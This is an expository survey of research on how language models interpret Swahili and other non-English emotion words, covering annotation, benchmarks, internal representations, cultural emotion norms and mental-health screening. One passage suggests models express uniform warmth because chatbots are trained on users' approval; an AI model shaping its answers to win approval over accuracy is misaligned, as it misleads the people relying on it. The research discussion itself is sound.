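If annotators notice the verb, they might label "nahisi wivu" and "naona wivu" differently, perhaps joy for one and anger for the other. They might also give neither phrase a label. Either way, the labels would not record that the writer was talking about "wivu".

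The rule for combining ratings can hide more. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators gave it 1 or more and the average is above 0.5. Suppose three people read a text about envy:

| | Anger | Sadness | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Final label | no | no | no |

All three annotators saw an emotion, but the text is labeled neutral because no two chose the same one. This may be rare, but about half of the Swahili texts are labeled neutral, and a text whose emotion fits none of the six labels well is the kind annotators would disagree about. Muhammad and colleagues published the individual ratings, so researchers could look for such cases.

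The team reports good reliability. They repeatedly split each text's annotators into two random groups and checked how often both groups produced the same result. Scores ranged from 60% to more than 90% across languages. Each Swahili text had three annotators, so the split compared one person with two. High agreement would show that the three applied the labels consistently, but people can consistently apply a category they would never use themselves.

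### Low scores with several explanations

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum et al., 2025) used the data for a competition that drew more than 700 participants. The organisers ranked systems by their F1 score in predicting the labels, averaged over the emotions. One track allowed training on the language being tested, and another allowed training only on other languages.

| | Annotators per text | Training texts | Best F1, trained on this language | Best F1, trained only on others |
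|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 to 30 | 2,768 | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Hausa | 5 | 2,145 | 0.751 | 0.709 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 2,451 | 0.657 | 0.508 |
| Igbo | 3 | 2,880 | 0.600 | 0.605 |
| Swahili | 3 | 3,307 | 0.386 | 0.381 |

The best score on Swahili was 0.386. Among the 28 languages in the first track, only Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, had a lower top score. A system that always guessed the most common label would have scored 0.179 on Swahili. These results are from early 2025 and come from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. No newer scores for the Swahili set seem to be available, so we can't say how well current models would do.

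The models' limited ability in Swahili is unlikely to fully explain their low scores on Swahili. Kinyarwanda, also a Bantu language, has fewer speakers and had fewer training texts here, yet its best score was 0.657. The Swahili data is probably part of the problem, because headlines often show little emotion and the labels depend on three people's opinions.

The Swahili training texts also barely helped. If the annotators had used "anger" in a consistent but distinctly Swahili way, training on the 3,307 examples should have improved a system's results. Perhaps the annotators used the labels much as annotators of other languages did, so examples in other languages served just as well. But noisy labels would produce the same result, because a system could learn little from them. The comparison is even rougher because different teams led the two tracks.

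The five models that Muhammad and colleagues tested on their data tended to do better with English prompts than with prompts in the language of the text. Bareiß, Klinger and Barnes (2024) found much the same in *English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification*, which tested older models on 18 languages, not including Swahili. On the dataset that covered all 18, English prompts raised F1 by 0.025 on average.

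Models could score higher with English prompts without understanding emotions better in English, because the correct answers in these tests are English categories. The annotators' guide uses the category "anger", but a Swahili prompt uses "hasira", which may have different boundaries. A model that applied "hasira" exactly as Swahili speakers do could therefore lose points. The gap could also come from poor translations of the prompts or from a model's weaker ability to follow instructions in other languages.

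Oketch and colleagues collected 2,170 free-text answers from Kenyans about health, including what makes them most anxious or worried at the doctor's office. Instead of assigning emotion labels, models used these answers to predict each person's anxiety score on a questionnaire. The best correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.204, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

Some answers may not contain the information needed to predict the writer's score. One person who scored 0.95 and another who scored 0.31 both wrote that they worried about the cost and about not knowing what illness they had. But an earlier English study with a similar design got much better predictions, so missing information probably doesn't fully explain the weaker results in Swahili. The answers may be more useful than the predictions for research on emotion words, because people wrote them in Swahili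 about their own worries.

### Comparing 15 languages through the same labels

In *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages*, Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues (2025) compared cultures using this collection and related data. They found that annotators often chose anger together with disgust, and sadness together with fear. They argue that the pairing of sadness with fear suggests a psychological connection that "transcends cultural boundaries".

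The data can't show how Swahili speakers pair emotions, because the pair counts combine all the languages and those with many multi-label texts dominate. According to Muhammad and colleagues, about 40% of the Nigerian Pidgin texts have more than one label, compared with 3% to 4% of the Swahili texts. That comes to roughly 2,450 texts in Nigerian Pidgin and 190 in Swahili. Swahili speakers could pair emotions quite differently from other speakers without visibly changing the total. Even separate counts for each language would only show how annotators combined six English-defined labels.

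The differences between languages are just as hard to interpret. In the same analysis, 66% of isiXhosa texts are positive but only 15% of isiZulu ones, although the languages are very similar and the texts came from the same source. Ahmad and colleagues find this surprising and call for further study. Each language had only three annotators, so the annotators or the choice of texts seem more likely causes than culture.

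Emakhuwa and Mozambican Portuguese have practically identical results, with 20.2% of texts negative and 23.5% positive in both. Muhammad and colleagues explain that the Emakhuwa texts are translations of the Portuguese ones and have the same reliability scores. The labels were evidently carried over from the Portuguese texts, so the Emakhuwa figures describe how people read Portuguese.

### De Bruyne's objection and the case for fixed labels

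In 2023, De Bruyne criticised the same practice in an earlier dataset, whose developers labelled English film subtitles by hand and copied the labels to translations in other languages. Another team took 27 feelings that Facebook users had attached to their own posts and reduced them to five categories in the same way for every language.

The broader objection is that multilingual emotion detection defeats its purpose of including more people. Training one model on many languages with shared labels assumes that those languages share emotion categories, and De Bruyne says this produces artificial categories that may not make sense to speakers of a particular language. Scores can improve without the model getting better at recognising what those speakers mean. Training on extra languages helped only when a language had little data of its own, so collecting more data in that language might have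 worked as well.

De Bruyne bases this objection on the claim that psychologists have disproved universal emotions, which is stronger than the evidence supports. But the objection doesn't depend on that claim, because if the words differ in meaning, a shared label is a problem even if everyone has the same feelings.

The proposed alternative is to collect texts written by native speakers and have native speakers label them with their own emotion words and rate their valence and arousal. For Swahili, annotators might choose from "hasira", "huzuni", "wivu", "kinyongo" and "wasiwasi" (worry). The ratings would allow only a coarse comparison with other languages, since valence and arousal don't separate anger from fear.

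There is still a good case for fixed labels. They let researchers compare 28 languages in one competition and reuse training data from one language in another, which matters most for languages with almost no data of their own. A newsroom that wants to find angry comments doesn't need to know which kind of anger they express. Six broad labels are also far more than Swahili had before. Apart from cases like Emakhuwa, Muhammad and colleagues mostly used original texts and fluent annotators, as De Bruyne recommends. De Bruyne accepts multilingual models as a compromise where data is really scarce.

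Researchers could combine the two approaches with little extra work by asking annotators to keep the six labels and also write down the word they would use for the feeling. If annotators wrote "hasira" for half the texts marked "anger" and "kinyongo" for a quarter, researchers would have a Swahili distinction that is lost in the current labels.

### Swahili inside Gemma 4

In *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, Said and Shock (2026) give the most detailed account of how a recent model represents Swahili. They studied Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, in nine African languages, with Danish, Finnish and Quechua for comparison. They used 1,628 English sentences about cities, languages, foods and landmarks, half of them African and half Western, and had another Google model translate them.

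They then trained a probe on the English sentences to tell which of the four kinds of thing a sentence was about, and tried it on the other languages. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also calculated a direction in each language from Western to African sentences, and measured its angle from the English one. An angle of 0° means the same direction, and 90° means no relation. These are some of the results at layer 19 of 60:

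| | English probe's accuracy | Angle from the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 71% | 26° |
| Swahili | 61% | 75° |
| Finnish | 55% | 42° |
| Amharic | 54% | 54° |
| Yoruba | 26% | 76° |

The probe worked better on Swahili than on any other African language. Familiar spellings can't be the main reason, since Yoruba also uses the Latin alphabet and scored at chance, while Amharic has its own script and scored 54%. Names of places and foods may still have helped, since some, like "Bamako", look the same in English and Swahili. The model seems to represent Swahili well enough to make testing it on Swahili emotion words worthwhile.

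Swahili's direction for telling a city from a food is close to English's, but its direction for contrasting Africa with the West is 75° away from English's (a cosine of 0.26). The African languages' directions were much more similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.75, than to those of the other three languages, with an average of 0.35. A language can therefore be close to English on one distinction and far from it on another in the same layer, so a high score on cities and foods is little evidence about "hasira".

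Nobody checked the translations, and errors in them could affect both measures. When native speakers reviewed machine-translated Swahili prompts for *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), they found anglicised phrasing throughout and an invented word for "Sikh", "Msikh", instead of "Mkalasinga". If the sentences given to Gemma had similar faults, the Swahili vectors would look more English than vectors from natural Swahili would.

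Said and Shock also steered the model towards particular countries. They made a Kenya direction from 200 pairs of English sentences and added it while the model completed English prompts that named no country. In one example, steering changed the completion from the nickname of Australia's football team to that of Kenya's. At the best steering strength, 68% of completions were recognisably Kenyan, compared with 5% for random directions.

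This would be a poor way to get a model to use Swahili emotion categories. The direction came from English sentences about Kenya, and the test measured content such as names. A model could mention the right football team and still use "wivu" as an English speaker uses "envy". The study did not test emotion or steer the model in Swahili.

### A test of Swahili emotion words

A direct test would begin with expressions rather than single words, because the meaning of "wivu" seems to depend on its verb. Researchers could search Swahili social media and answers like those from Kenya for the words that follow "nasikia", "naona", "nahisi" and "nina", much as Deas and Turcan's team searched Reddit for "I feel". Native speakers would remove anything that isn't a feeling. Thirty common expressions would be enough for a first study. Researchers would make separate lists for English and Mandarin in the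 same way.

Mandarin is a useful third language because models handle it well and it isn't related to English or Swahili. Arabic would be a worse choice because Swahili has borrowed emotion words from it, so a resemblance between the two could come from the languages themselves rather than from the model.

The three lists wouldn't match word for word, and they don't have to. Researchers would write 40 short situations without emotion words, with a share from writers of each language. In one, a neighbour's daughter might win a scholarship that your own daughter also wanted. People would rate how well each expression in their language fits each situation, from 0 to 100. Two situations are similar in a language if the same expressions fit both:

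similarity(a, b) = correlation between the 30 ratings for situation a and the 30 for situation b

This gives 780 pairs of situations in every language, so researchers can compare the three groups of speakers without deciding whether "hasira" means "anger". Human translators would have to put the situations into natural Swahili, because machine translation evidently can't be trusted to do it. With 15 people per rating and 100 ratings each, the study would need about 180 speakers of each language.

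The Swahili panel should include Tanzanians and Kenyans. Oketch and colleagues describe how Kenyans mix Swahili with English, other local languages, and Sheng, an urban slang. If the two countries' ratings differ greatly, a single average would describe neither group well. Raters should also report how much English they use, since people who speak it every day may have moved closer to English categories.

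The model would do the same rating task in Swahili, and then in English and Mandarin to check that it can do the task at all. As with Korean, the model imposes English categories if its Swahili ratings match English speakers better than Swahili speakers' ratings do. Suppose that, after correction for noise, Swahili speakers correlate at 0.65 with English speakers and 0.60 with Mandarin speakers, and that English and Mandarin speakers also correlate at 0.60. The main hypotheses then predict roughly these correlations for the model's Swahili ratings:

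| If the model | With Swahili speakers | With English speakers | With Mandarin speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows Swahili speakers | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| copies English | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| uses a generic pattern | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| knows Swahili poorly | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without Mandarin, the third row would look like a mild case of English imposition, because 0.75 is higher than 0.65. A real model might fall between rows.

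A few items are worth examining individually rather than only as part of an average. Speakers would first confirm that "damu ilichemka" means fear and that the meaning of "wivu" depends on the verb used with it. The model would then read each expression in a short Swahili message that doesn't otherwise reveal the feeling, and choose which of two situations the writer was in. If it chooses an insult over a threat for "damu ilichemka", it is probably reading the phrase as the English idiom "my blood boiled".

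The last step is to check whether the model uses the difference between the two kinds of "wivu". In an open model such as Gemma 4, researchers could take the average vectors for "naona wivu" and "nahisi wivu" in the same stories and subtract one from the other. But the result would also contain the ordinary difference between the two verbs. "Baridi" (cold) helps here, because people can say that they feel cold with either verb. Subtracting its difference leaves the part specific to envy:

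d = [h(naona wivu) − h(nahisi wivu)] − [h(naona baridi) − h(nahisi baridi)]

Researchers would add d while the model continues a story about someone who says "nahisi wivu". Swahili speakers who don't know which stories were steered would judge whether the character wishes the other person well. If the model has learned the Swahili distinction, adding d should make the character more resentful, while adding random directions of the same length should not. A model that treats both expressions as English "envy" or knows little Swahili should show no such effect, but the ratings would distinguish these two cases.

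## Whose emotion norms a model should follow

Even if a model uses "wivu" as Swahili speakers do, its developers still have to decide whether it should advise someone who envies a neighbour to admit the envy or hide it. People disagree about such norms within countries as well as between them.

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to build AI for people with differing values and norms. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) argues that the usual training method works against this goal. Developers ask people which of a model's answers they prefer, then train the model towards the average preference, which treats disagreement as noise. The paper defines three forms of pluralism that a model could aim for instead.

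### One question, three kinds of pluralism

Take a question that Havaldar's team put to GPT-4: how would you feel if your parents moved in with you right after your wedding?

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. For a question x, the window is:

W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

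An answer is reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant share of people would agree with it. The model might reply that some newlyweds would be glad of the help, some would worry about privacy, and some would be angry that nobody had asked them. But somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a plain list can make a rare view look as common as a popular one.

A steerable model takes an attribute, such as a culture or a value, along with the prompt and adapts its answer to it. If a user says that parents always live with the eldest son in her family, the model would accept that and perhaps suggest how to share a kitchen. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats both adapting to a culture and personalising for one user as steering. But "I am Indian" applies to more than a billion people, so it is less specific to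 the user than a description of her own family.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen group G does:

P(model answers y to x) = P(a member of G answers y to x)

Suppose 55% of newlyweds in a city would be pleased, 30% uneasy and 15% indifferent. A model that matched these proportions would sound pleased in about 55 of every 100 conversations. This is useful for testing a survey before paying to run it, but it's a strange way to advise anyone, because each user would get an answer picked at random. Someone also has to choose which group the model should match, and newlyweds in Delhi may answer differently from Hindi speakers in general.

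It seems best for a chatbot to follow the user's outlook when the user has stated one and otherwise to describe a range of reactions. Describing a range may not require a complex system, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do it, while an earlier system merged the answers of separate models for different communities.

### How well models know emotion norms

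*CULEMO* has 400 questions, such as how you would feel if a guest left food on their plate, and none of them contains an emotion word. At least five people in each of six countries answered every question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority's choice became the correct answer for that country. These answers differ a lot between countries. Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates share an answer on 55% of the questions, while Germany and India share one on only 29%.

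GPT-4 missed some of these differences even when the prompt named the country. Asked about parents who arrange your marriage without your input, it answered "anger" for all six countries. Most people gave that answer in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, but "neutral" was the most common answer in the other four.

The published scores make it possible to separate the effect of naming the country from that of the prompt's language. These are averages for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two Claude 3-generation models, over the five countries other than the United States:

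| Prompt | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 47% | 50% |
| In the local language | 46% | 48% |

Naming the country helped these models slightly but lowered the English scores of six smaller open models by about 3 points on average, mainly because one small Llama model did much worse. The paper's text describes larger gains, including 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi, but its tables show GPT-4 scoring 41% without the country and 40% with it.

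The effect of the prompt's language seems to depend mostly on how well the model handles that language. When the prompt named the country, GPT-4 did about equally well on Mexico in English and Spanish (64% and 65%), but its score for Ethiopia fell from 54% in English to 29% in Amharic.

For Germany at least, the accuracy figures mostly measure how often a model answers "neutral". That is the correct answer to 87% of the German questions, so a program that always gave it would beat every model in the test, the best of which scored 72%.

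*Expressing Social Emotions* avoids this problem by using ratings. It draws on a psychological study in which 598 adults in the United States, Mexico and Chile rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four situations, such as doing well in an exam. The American participants were all white. The researchers asked six models the same questions, 190 times each, and told them to answer as a person from one of these groups.

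The comparison distinguishes engaging social emotions, such as guilt and friendly feelings, which tie people to others, from disengaging ones, such as pride and anger, which assert the individual. The Mexicans and Chileans expressed engaging emotions more strongly, while the Americans expressed disengaging ones more strongly. All six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly for every group, so they misrepresented the Americans.

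That result counts against the view that models simply impose American norms, since white Americans are well represented in the training data. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to sound warm because developers train chatbots on users' approval. If so, the warmth that users everywhere encounter may come from chatbot training rather than American norms, and adding local text to the training data wouldn't necessarily change it.

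For the Mexican and Chilean personas, models reproduced human findings better when prompted in English than in Spanish. The researchers gave a model 1 point for each of eight human findings it reproduced and subtracted 1 for each it reversed. The six models averaged 2.3 with Spanish prompts and 4.7 with English ones, and every model scored higher in English.

The models' answers were also too uniform. If pᵢ is the share of answers at point i on the six-point scale, the effective number of points in use is:

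N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Someone who uses all six points equally often scores 6, and a model that answers 5 in 80% of runs and 6 in the rest scores about 1.6. The three groups of people averaged between 4.9 and 5.3, and the models between 2.8 and 3.3, so by this measure the models are far from distributional pluralism. Making their output more random didn't reliably bring it closer to people's answers.

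### The writer's culture and the reader's

When a Brazilian reads a Finn's account of a quarrel, both the writer's culture and the reader's are involved. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, tested the effect of each separately. They used 5,250 accounts in which students in 15 countries described a time they had felt one of seven emotions. Six models had to name the emotion while playing a person from each of those countries.

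GPT-4o's accuracy depended far more on the writer's country than on the persona. Average accuracy ranged from 62% for accounts from China to 80% for accounts from Austria and Malawi, but only from 72% to 75% across personas. Matching the persona to the writer's country made almost no difference, as the 15 matched pairs averaged 74%, the same as all pairs together. The clearest exception was China, where accuracy was 67% with the Chinese persona and 62% across all personas.

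Turdubaeva and Lee conclude that systems should consider the writer's cultural background. The data only modestly support this, because the accounts date from the 1990s and the models saw all of them in English. Chinese accounts may have been harder for the models because they were shorter or the translations were worse. The models also confused guilt with shame and often labelled disgust and shame as sadness. Some of those errors could come from the labels, if the Chinese word on a questionnaire covered different situations from the English word the researchers used for scoring.

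### Why category boundaries come before values

The same difficulty affects any survey that uses emotion words to measure norms. *Expressing Social Emotions* counts frustration, like anger, as a disengaging emotion, which suits the English word. But if the Mexican and Chilean participants rated "frustración", and use it as Soriano and Ogarkova's Spanish speakers do, they were rating something closer to discouragement.

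Suppose that after a bad exam, people in both groups would express anger at a strength of 4 and discouragement at 2. English speakers then rate "frustration" like anger, and Spanish speakers rate "frustración" like discouragement:

| | Anger | "Frustration" or "frustración" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spanish speakers | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A psychologist would conclude that Spanish speakers hold back disengaging emotions, even though the two groups would behave identically. The real study used eight social emotions, so one word couldn't have produced all the differences in it, but it could have changed their size.

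Feedback from raters can go wrong in the same way. Suppose raters must judge whether a reply "acknowledges the user's frustration". An English speaker may look for recognition of a grievance, and a Spanish speaker for comfort. They may choose different replies even if they agree on how to treat an angry person and a discouraged one. Averaging their choices would mix the two meanings, and a steerable model would learn a difference in values that doesn't exist. A distributionally pluralistic model could match both groups' answers perfectly and still repeat the mistake.

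Emotion data can also hide real differences between countries. The guidelines for *CULEMO* required annotators to label shame as guilt, so if a question makes most people in one country feel ashamed and most people in another feel guilty, the data will show the same emotion for both.

Surveys could reduce these errors by asking about behaviour before asking about emotion words. "Would you raise your voice?" and "Would you want to be alone?" are easier to translate than "Would you be frustrated?", and Soriano and Ogarkova's 95 features include many items of this kind. Many disagreements, such as whether parents should live with a married couple, don't depend on emotion words.

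### Language, nationality and stereotypes

Language is a poor guide to culture, a limitation Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge in their own study, which treated the two as the same. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Mexico City may have different norms about pride or family. A message in Spanish is still good evidence of what its writer means by "frustrado", even allowing for regional differences, but much weaker evidence of whether the writer wants to live with their parents. A model can therefore use the language to interpret the writer's words without assuming which norms the writer holds.

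Even people who share a language and a region disagree about emotion norms. Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues (2024), in *Are Generative Language Models Multicultural?*, asked 18 Hausa speakers in Nigeria whether ChatGPT's answers to 37 questions about feelings were likely to come from a Hausa speaker. The prompts told ChatGPT that it lived in Northern Nigeria. On average, 8.2 people thought an answer was likely, 5.2 thought it unlikely, and the rest were undecided. Almost nobody accepted some answers, such as the one about a young person leaving home at 18. But for a typical answer, none of the three verdicts had a majority. Some of this disagreement may have been about ChatGPT's wording, so it doesn't measure exactly how much Hausa speakers' norms differ.

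Many people also use several languages. Someone who speaks Korean with her mother and English with her manager may follow different norms in each relationship, and some of her Korean words may have taken on English meanings. The language of the conversation is a reasonable starting point for interpreting her words, provided she can correct the model.

The most serious objection is that adapting to a presumed culture can produce stereotypes. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) asked four models to play people of 110 nationalities and say what they would feel in situations from the same collection that Turdubaeva and Lee used. The models chose shame more often for Asia-Pacific countries, and fear and joy more often for African ones. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, a small Llama model playing a Chinese person answered "shame" and mentioned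 Confucian values. When playing an American, it answered "anxiety" and mentioned worry about the relationship.

These portrayals were also inaccurate. When the models had to choose from seven emotions, they identified shame in only 34% of the Chinese accounts of it and 20% of the American ones. The study didn't test the models without an assigned nationality, so we can't tell whether assigning one made their answers worse. Leaving out the nationality wouldn't remove the risk of stereotyping, since *StereoTales* (2026) finds that models' stereotypes change substantially with the language of the prompt.

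A partial solution is to distinguish a country's custom from what the person wants. *The Culture Within* (2026) describes a training setup for requests that depart from custom. A teacher model receives the country's documented norm and the person's request, then writes the answer that a student model should learn to give. For the newlywed, the model would accept that she doesn't want her parents to move in, and use the custom only to anticipate how they might react. This doesn't help when users haven't said what they want.

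A shared vocabulary helps people understand one another, which is an argument for keeping the English categories. A Kenyan patient and a Swedish doctor need words that both know, often English ones. That is a good reason to offer translations, but not to hide what they lose. A model can translate "frustrado" as "frustrated" and add "more discouraged than angry". Without that note, a doctor may think the patient is angry and expect a complaint.

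### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Naming the user's country is the simplest remedy, but it seems to work much better for facts than for feelings. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between local and American answers about names, cities and customs. For questions about Turkey, adding a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" raised the share of correct local answers by Google's Gemma 2 from 56% to 91%, a far bigger gain than the 3 points in the CULEMO scores. However, naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and, according to an AI judge, more stereotyped.

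Steering the model's activations had less of this side effect. It raised the Turkish score to 70%, which is 40% of the gain from naming the country:

(70 − 56) / (91 − 56) = 0.40

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) got better results by steering with features inside a model that distinguish 22 countries and regions. When prompts for creative writing named no culture, 60% of the answers were closest to the United States or the United Kingdom. In one version of Gemma 2, steering produced more culturally faithful answers than naming the country did in 48% of comparisons, and less faithful ones in 24%.

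But AI models judged those comparisons, and they may have favoured superficial cultural details. Mediterranean countries share a feature for olives, for example. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) trained a classifier to tell which nationality a story was written for. The classifier was almost perfect, but it did much worse when the researchers masked culturally associated words. A steered story could therefore mention the right food but still get a character's reaction to a death in the family wrong. Neither steering study tested emotion norms, and the work on country steering in Gemma 4 didn't either.

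In a model built for one language, English text doesn't compete with text in that language, and Havaldar and colleagues recommend developing better models of this kind. But text in a language doesn't always reflect a local outlook. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites research in which Arabic-only models favoured Western names and other Western references, as multilingual models did. A Swahili-only model would also miss most of what a multilingual model can learn from languages with more text.

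Training a multilingual model on more local data will probably help more with word meanings than with norms. Sorensen and colleagues expect it to help because a model that learns to predict a population's text learns how that population talks. The internal evidence on "frustrado" fits this, as do the findings that models trained on more languages rely less on English. The case is weaker for norms, since six models misdescribed white Americans despite having plenty of text by them. Developers may also have to change the feedback they use later in training, by using local raters and asking questions that don't depend on English emotion words.

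Asking the user has the least experimental support but the best rationale, because norms vary from person to person and the user knows their own. *CultureConverse* (2026), a simulation for testing assistants in East and Southeast Asia, instructs the assistant to consider asking about family customs, community expectations or religion in its first reply, and to present norms as common practice, not as absolutes. It isn't yet clear how much this improves advice about emotions.

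The model's choice of questions probably matters. Turdubaeva and Lee recommend encouraging users to state their cultural identity, but in their own experiment a nationality barely changed the accuracy of the answers. A model would learn more about the newlywed by asking "Is this usual in your family, and did you agree to it?" than by asking her nationality.

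## Emotional support and mental-health screening in other languages

Misunderstanding an emotion word can do more harm when the person using it is in distress. Suppose a woman in Nairobi writes "nafikiria sana" (I think too much) to a support chatbot. The system may treat the phrase as equivalent to an English label such as "worry" or "depression". That label can determine the reply, her risk score and whether the system refers her to a clinician, so a wrong label can keep her from getting the right help even if every later step works as designed.

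This can happen without visible translation when a developer trains a risk score on English examples and then applies it to other languages. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), a review, notes that much of the research relies on English datasets.

### What "thinking too much" means

"Kufikiria sana", or thinking too much, is an idiom of distress, a phrase a community uses to express suffering. *An ethnopsychology of idioms of distress in urban Kenya* (Mendenhall, Rinehart and colleagues, 2019) analyses life-history interviews with 100 patients at a public hospital in Nairobi. The interviewers asked about the Swahili words "huzuni" (sadness or grief) and "dhiki" (stress or agony), and about the English words "stress" and "depression". Patients brought up "kufikiria sana" themselves. They used it for a symptom of grief, stress or depression, and also as a general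 term for all three. The patients' thoughts were about money, the death of someone they loved, unsafe homes or neighbourhoods, and past trauma, according to *The strange words Kenya use to describe distress* (Mendenhall, 2019).

A chatbot that takes the phrase to mean worry could miss how serious the distress is. West, Nakubulwa and colleagues (2024), in *Okweraliikirira and Okwenyamira*, interviewed 42 people in Rakai, Uganda, about the distress of people living with HIV. Most interviews were in Luganda, and participants distinguished "okweraliikirira" (worry) from "okwenyamira" (deep or many thoughts). Both can involve sadness, withdrawal and trouble concentrating, but participants considered "okwenyamira" more severe and also associated it with hopelessness, disturbed sleep and anger. They linked both to missed HIV medication and suicide. One said that others might see anger in someone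 who is really "experiencing severe over thinking". Swahili speakers in Nairobi may not separate the two ideas in the same way, but a system that translated both Luganda words as "worry" would lose a distinction that matters for someone's safety.

Taking the phrase to mean depression also loses the reason for the distress. *Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 138 publications on such idioms around the world. Of the 53 that named a cause, 37 mentioned troubled relationships and 36 mentioned money or other structural barriers. A woman who can't stop thinking about school fees may need help with the fees more than treatment for a disorder. One Ugandan study in the review found that the thoughts did not centre on sad mood or loss of pleasure, the core symptoms of clinical depression.

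Thinking too much still overlaps with depression. In *Illness explanatory models of depression among young people in low-resource settings*, young people in Ghana and Zimbabwe listed it among the signs of depression. Kaiser's team found that 48 publications treated the idiom mainly as a symptom of a broader condition, 38 as a condition in itself and 27 as a cause of illness. But most comparisons with psychiatric diagnoses relied on descriptions, and only about a fifth used a screening questionnaire. Kaiser and colleagues warn against treating the idiom as another name for a psychiatric disorder. It would also be wrong to dismiss it as harmless, because 14 of the publications reported a belief that it can lead to death, including by suicide.

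Majid's objection to English labels applies here too, since "thinking too much" is an English name for dozens of different expressions. Backe, Bosire and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Too Much*, reviewed 60 publications from sub-Saharan Africa and concluded that researchers have to establish what the phrase means in each place. A chatbot that used one fixed definition for the whole continent would again treat different expressions as equivalent, on a larger scale.

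### How a label changes a risk score

The PHQ-8 is a common depression questionnaire with eight questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more is a usual threshold for further assessment. Suppose a system estimates the Nairobi woman's score from her messages instead of asking her the questions. She has written that she barely sleeps, is always tired, often can't concentrate, and thinks too much:

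| PHQ-8 question | Phrase treated as worry | Phrase treated as low mood |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble sleeping | 3 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 3 |
| Trouble concentrating | 2 | 2 |
| Feeling down or hopeless | 0 | 3 |
| Other four questions | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

The system refers her in one case and not in the other. Neither score is reliable, because nobody has asked about her mood.

Bodily symptoms can mislead a system in a similar way. *Madness or sadness?* describes "nger yec", a condition with every symptom in a standard definition of depression except excessive guilt. But for the Luo speakers who described it, the defining signs were pressure on the stomach and diarrhoea. If someone mentions only these signs, a system might give advice about an infection. The person may have one, so the system would need to ask about both infection and depression.

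*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) tested whether language models reproduce known cultural differences in the symptoms of depression. The models largely kept the same ranking of symptoms for every culture, and prompting in local languages helped only partly. The ranking concerns a disorder rather than an emotion word, but it could affect a referral in the same way.

### Depression detection in English, Spanish and Dutch

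Ries and colleagues warn of mental-health harms because, they say, models classify depression less accurately in some language communities than in others. They cite *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025), which used recordings of people in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam who completed the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire and talked about something they were looking forward to in the next week. The researchers transcribed the recordings automatically, passed the text through seven models, and trained a classifier on each model's representations to separate PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more from lower ones.

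They measured accuracy by averaging two figures, the share of high-scoring recordings that the classifier identified and the share of low-scoring ones. Guessing would give 50%. They also repeated the test with equal numbers of recordings from different age groups, from men and women, or both. Averaging the published scores over the seven models gives:

| Groups balanced | English | Spanish | Dutch |
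|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 62% | 68% | 61% |
| Severity and age | 65% | 51% | 58% |
| Severity and gender | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| Severity, age and gender | 58% | 57% | 55% |

Perez-Toro and colleagues conclude that English generally did best, followed by Spanish and Dutch. The last row follows that order, but the gap there is only about 3 points, and Spanish did best in the first row. Each run tested about 31 recordings (15% of 208), so one recording could change a score by about 3 points. The team found significant differences between languages for six of the seven models, but the averages don't show a consistent disadvantage for either Spanish or Dutch speakers.

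The study is even weaker evidence about emotion categories. The recordings averaged only 28 to 35 words and were about a pleasant subject, so a Spanish speaker might never have mentioned feeling "frustrado". The models are also old, and include GPT-2 from 2019. For a current screening tool, the study mainly shows that the apparent gap between languages can depend heavily on who is in the sample.

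### Better replies without better recognition

Empathy tests come closer to what a support chatbot does. *Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) adapts 1,280 English dialogues to Korean life, 40 for each of 32 emotions. It adds 80 dialogues about two emotions with no direct English equivalent: "jeong", an affection that grows through shared experience, and "han", a mixture of sorrow, resentment and a sense of injustice.

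Five models first chose an emotion label for a dialogue and then wrote a reply. On the 32 shared emotions, their average accuracy was 36.8% in English and 32.7% in Korean. Four Korean speakers rated the Korean replies from 1 to 5, including for cultural appropriateness:

| Model | Correct labels in Korean | Cultural appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| Mistral | 33.5% | 2.04 |
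| Qwen2 | 25.7% | 2.14 |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 30.3% | 3.71 |
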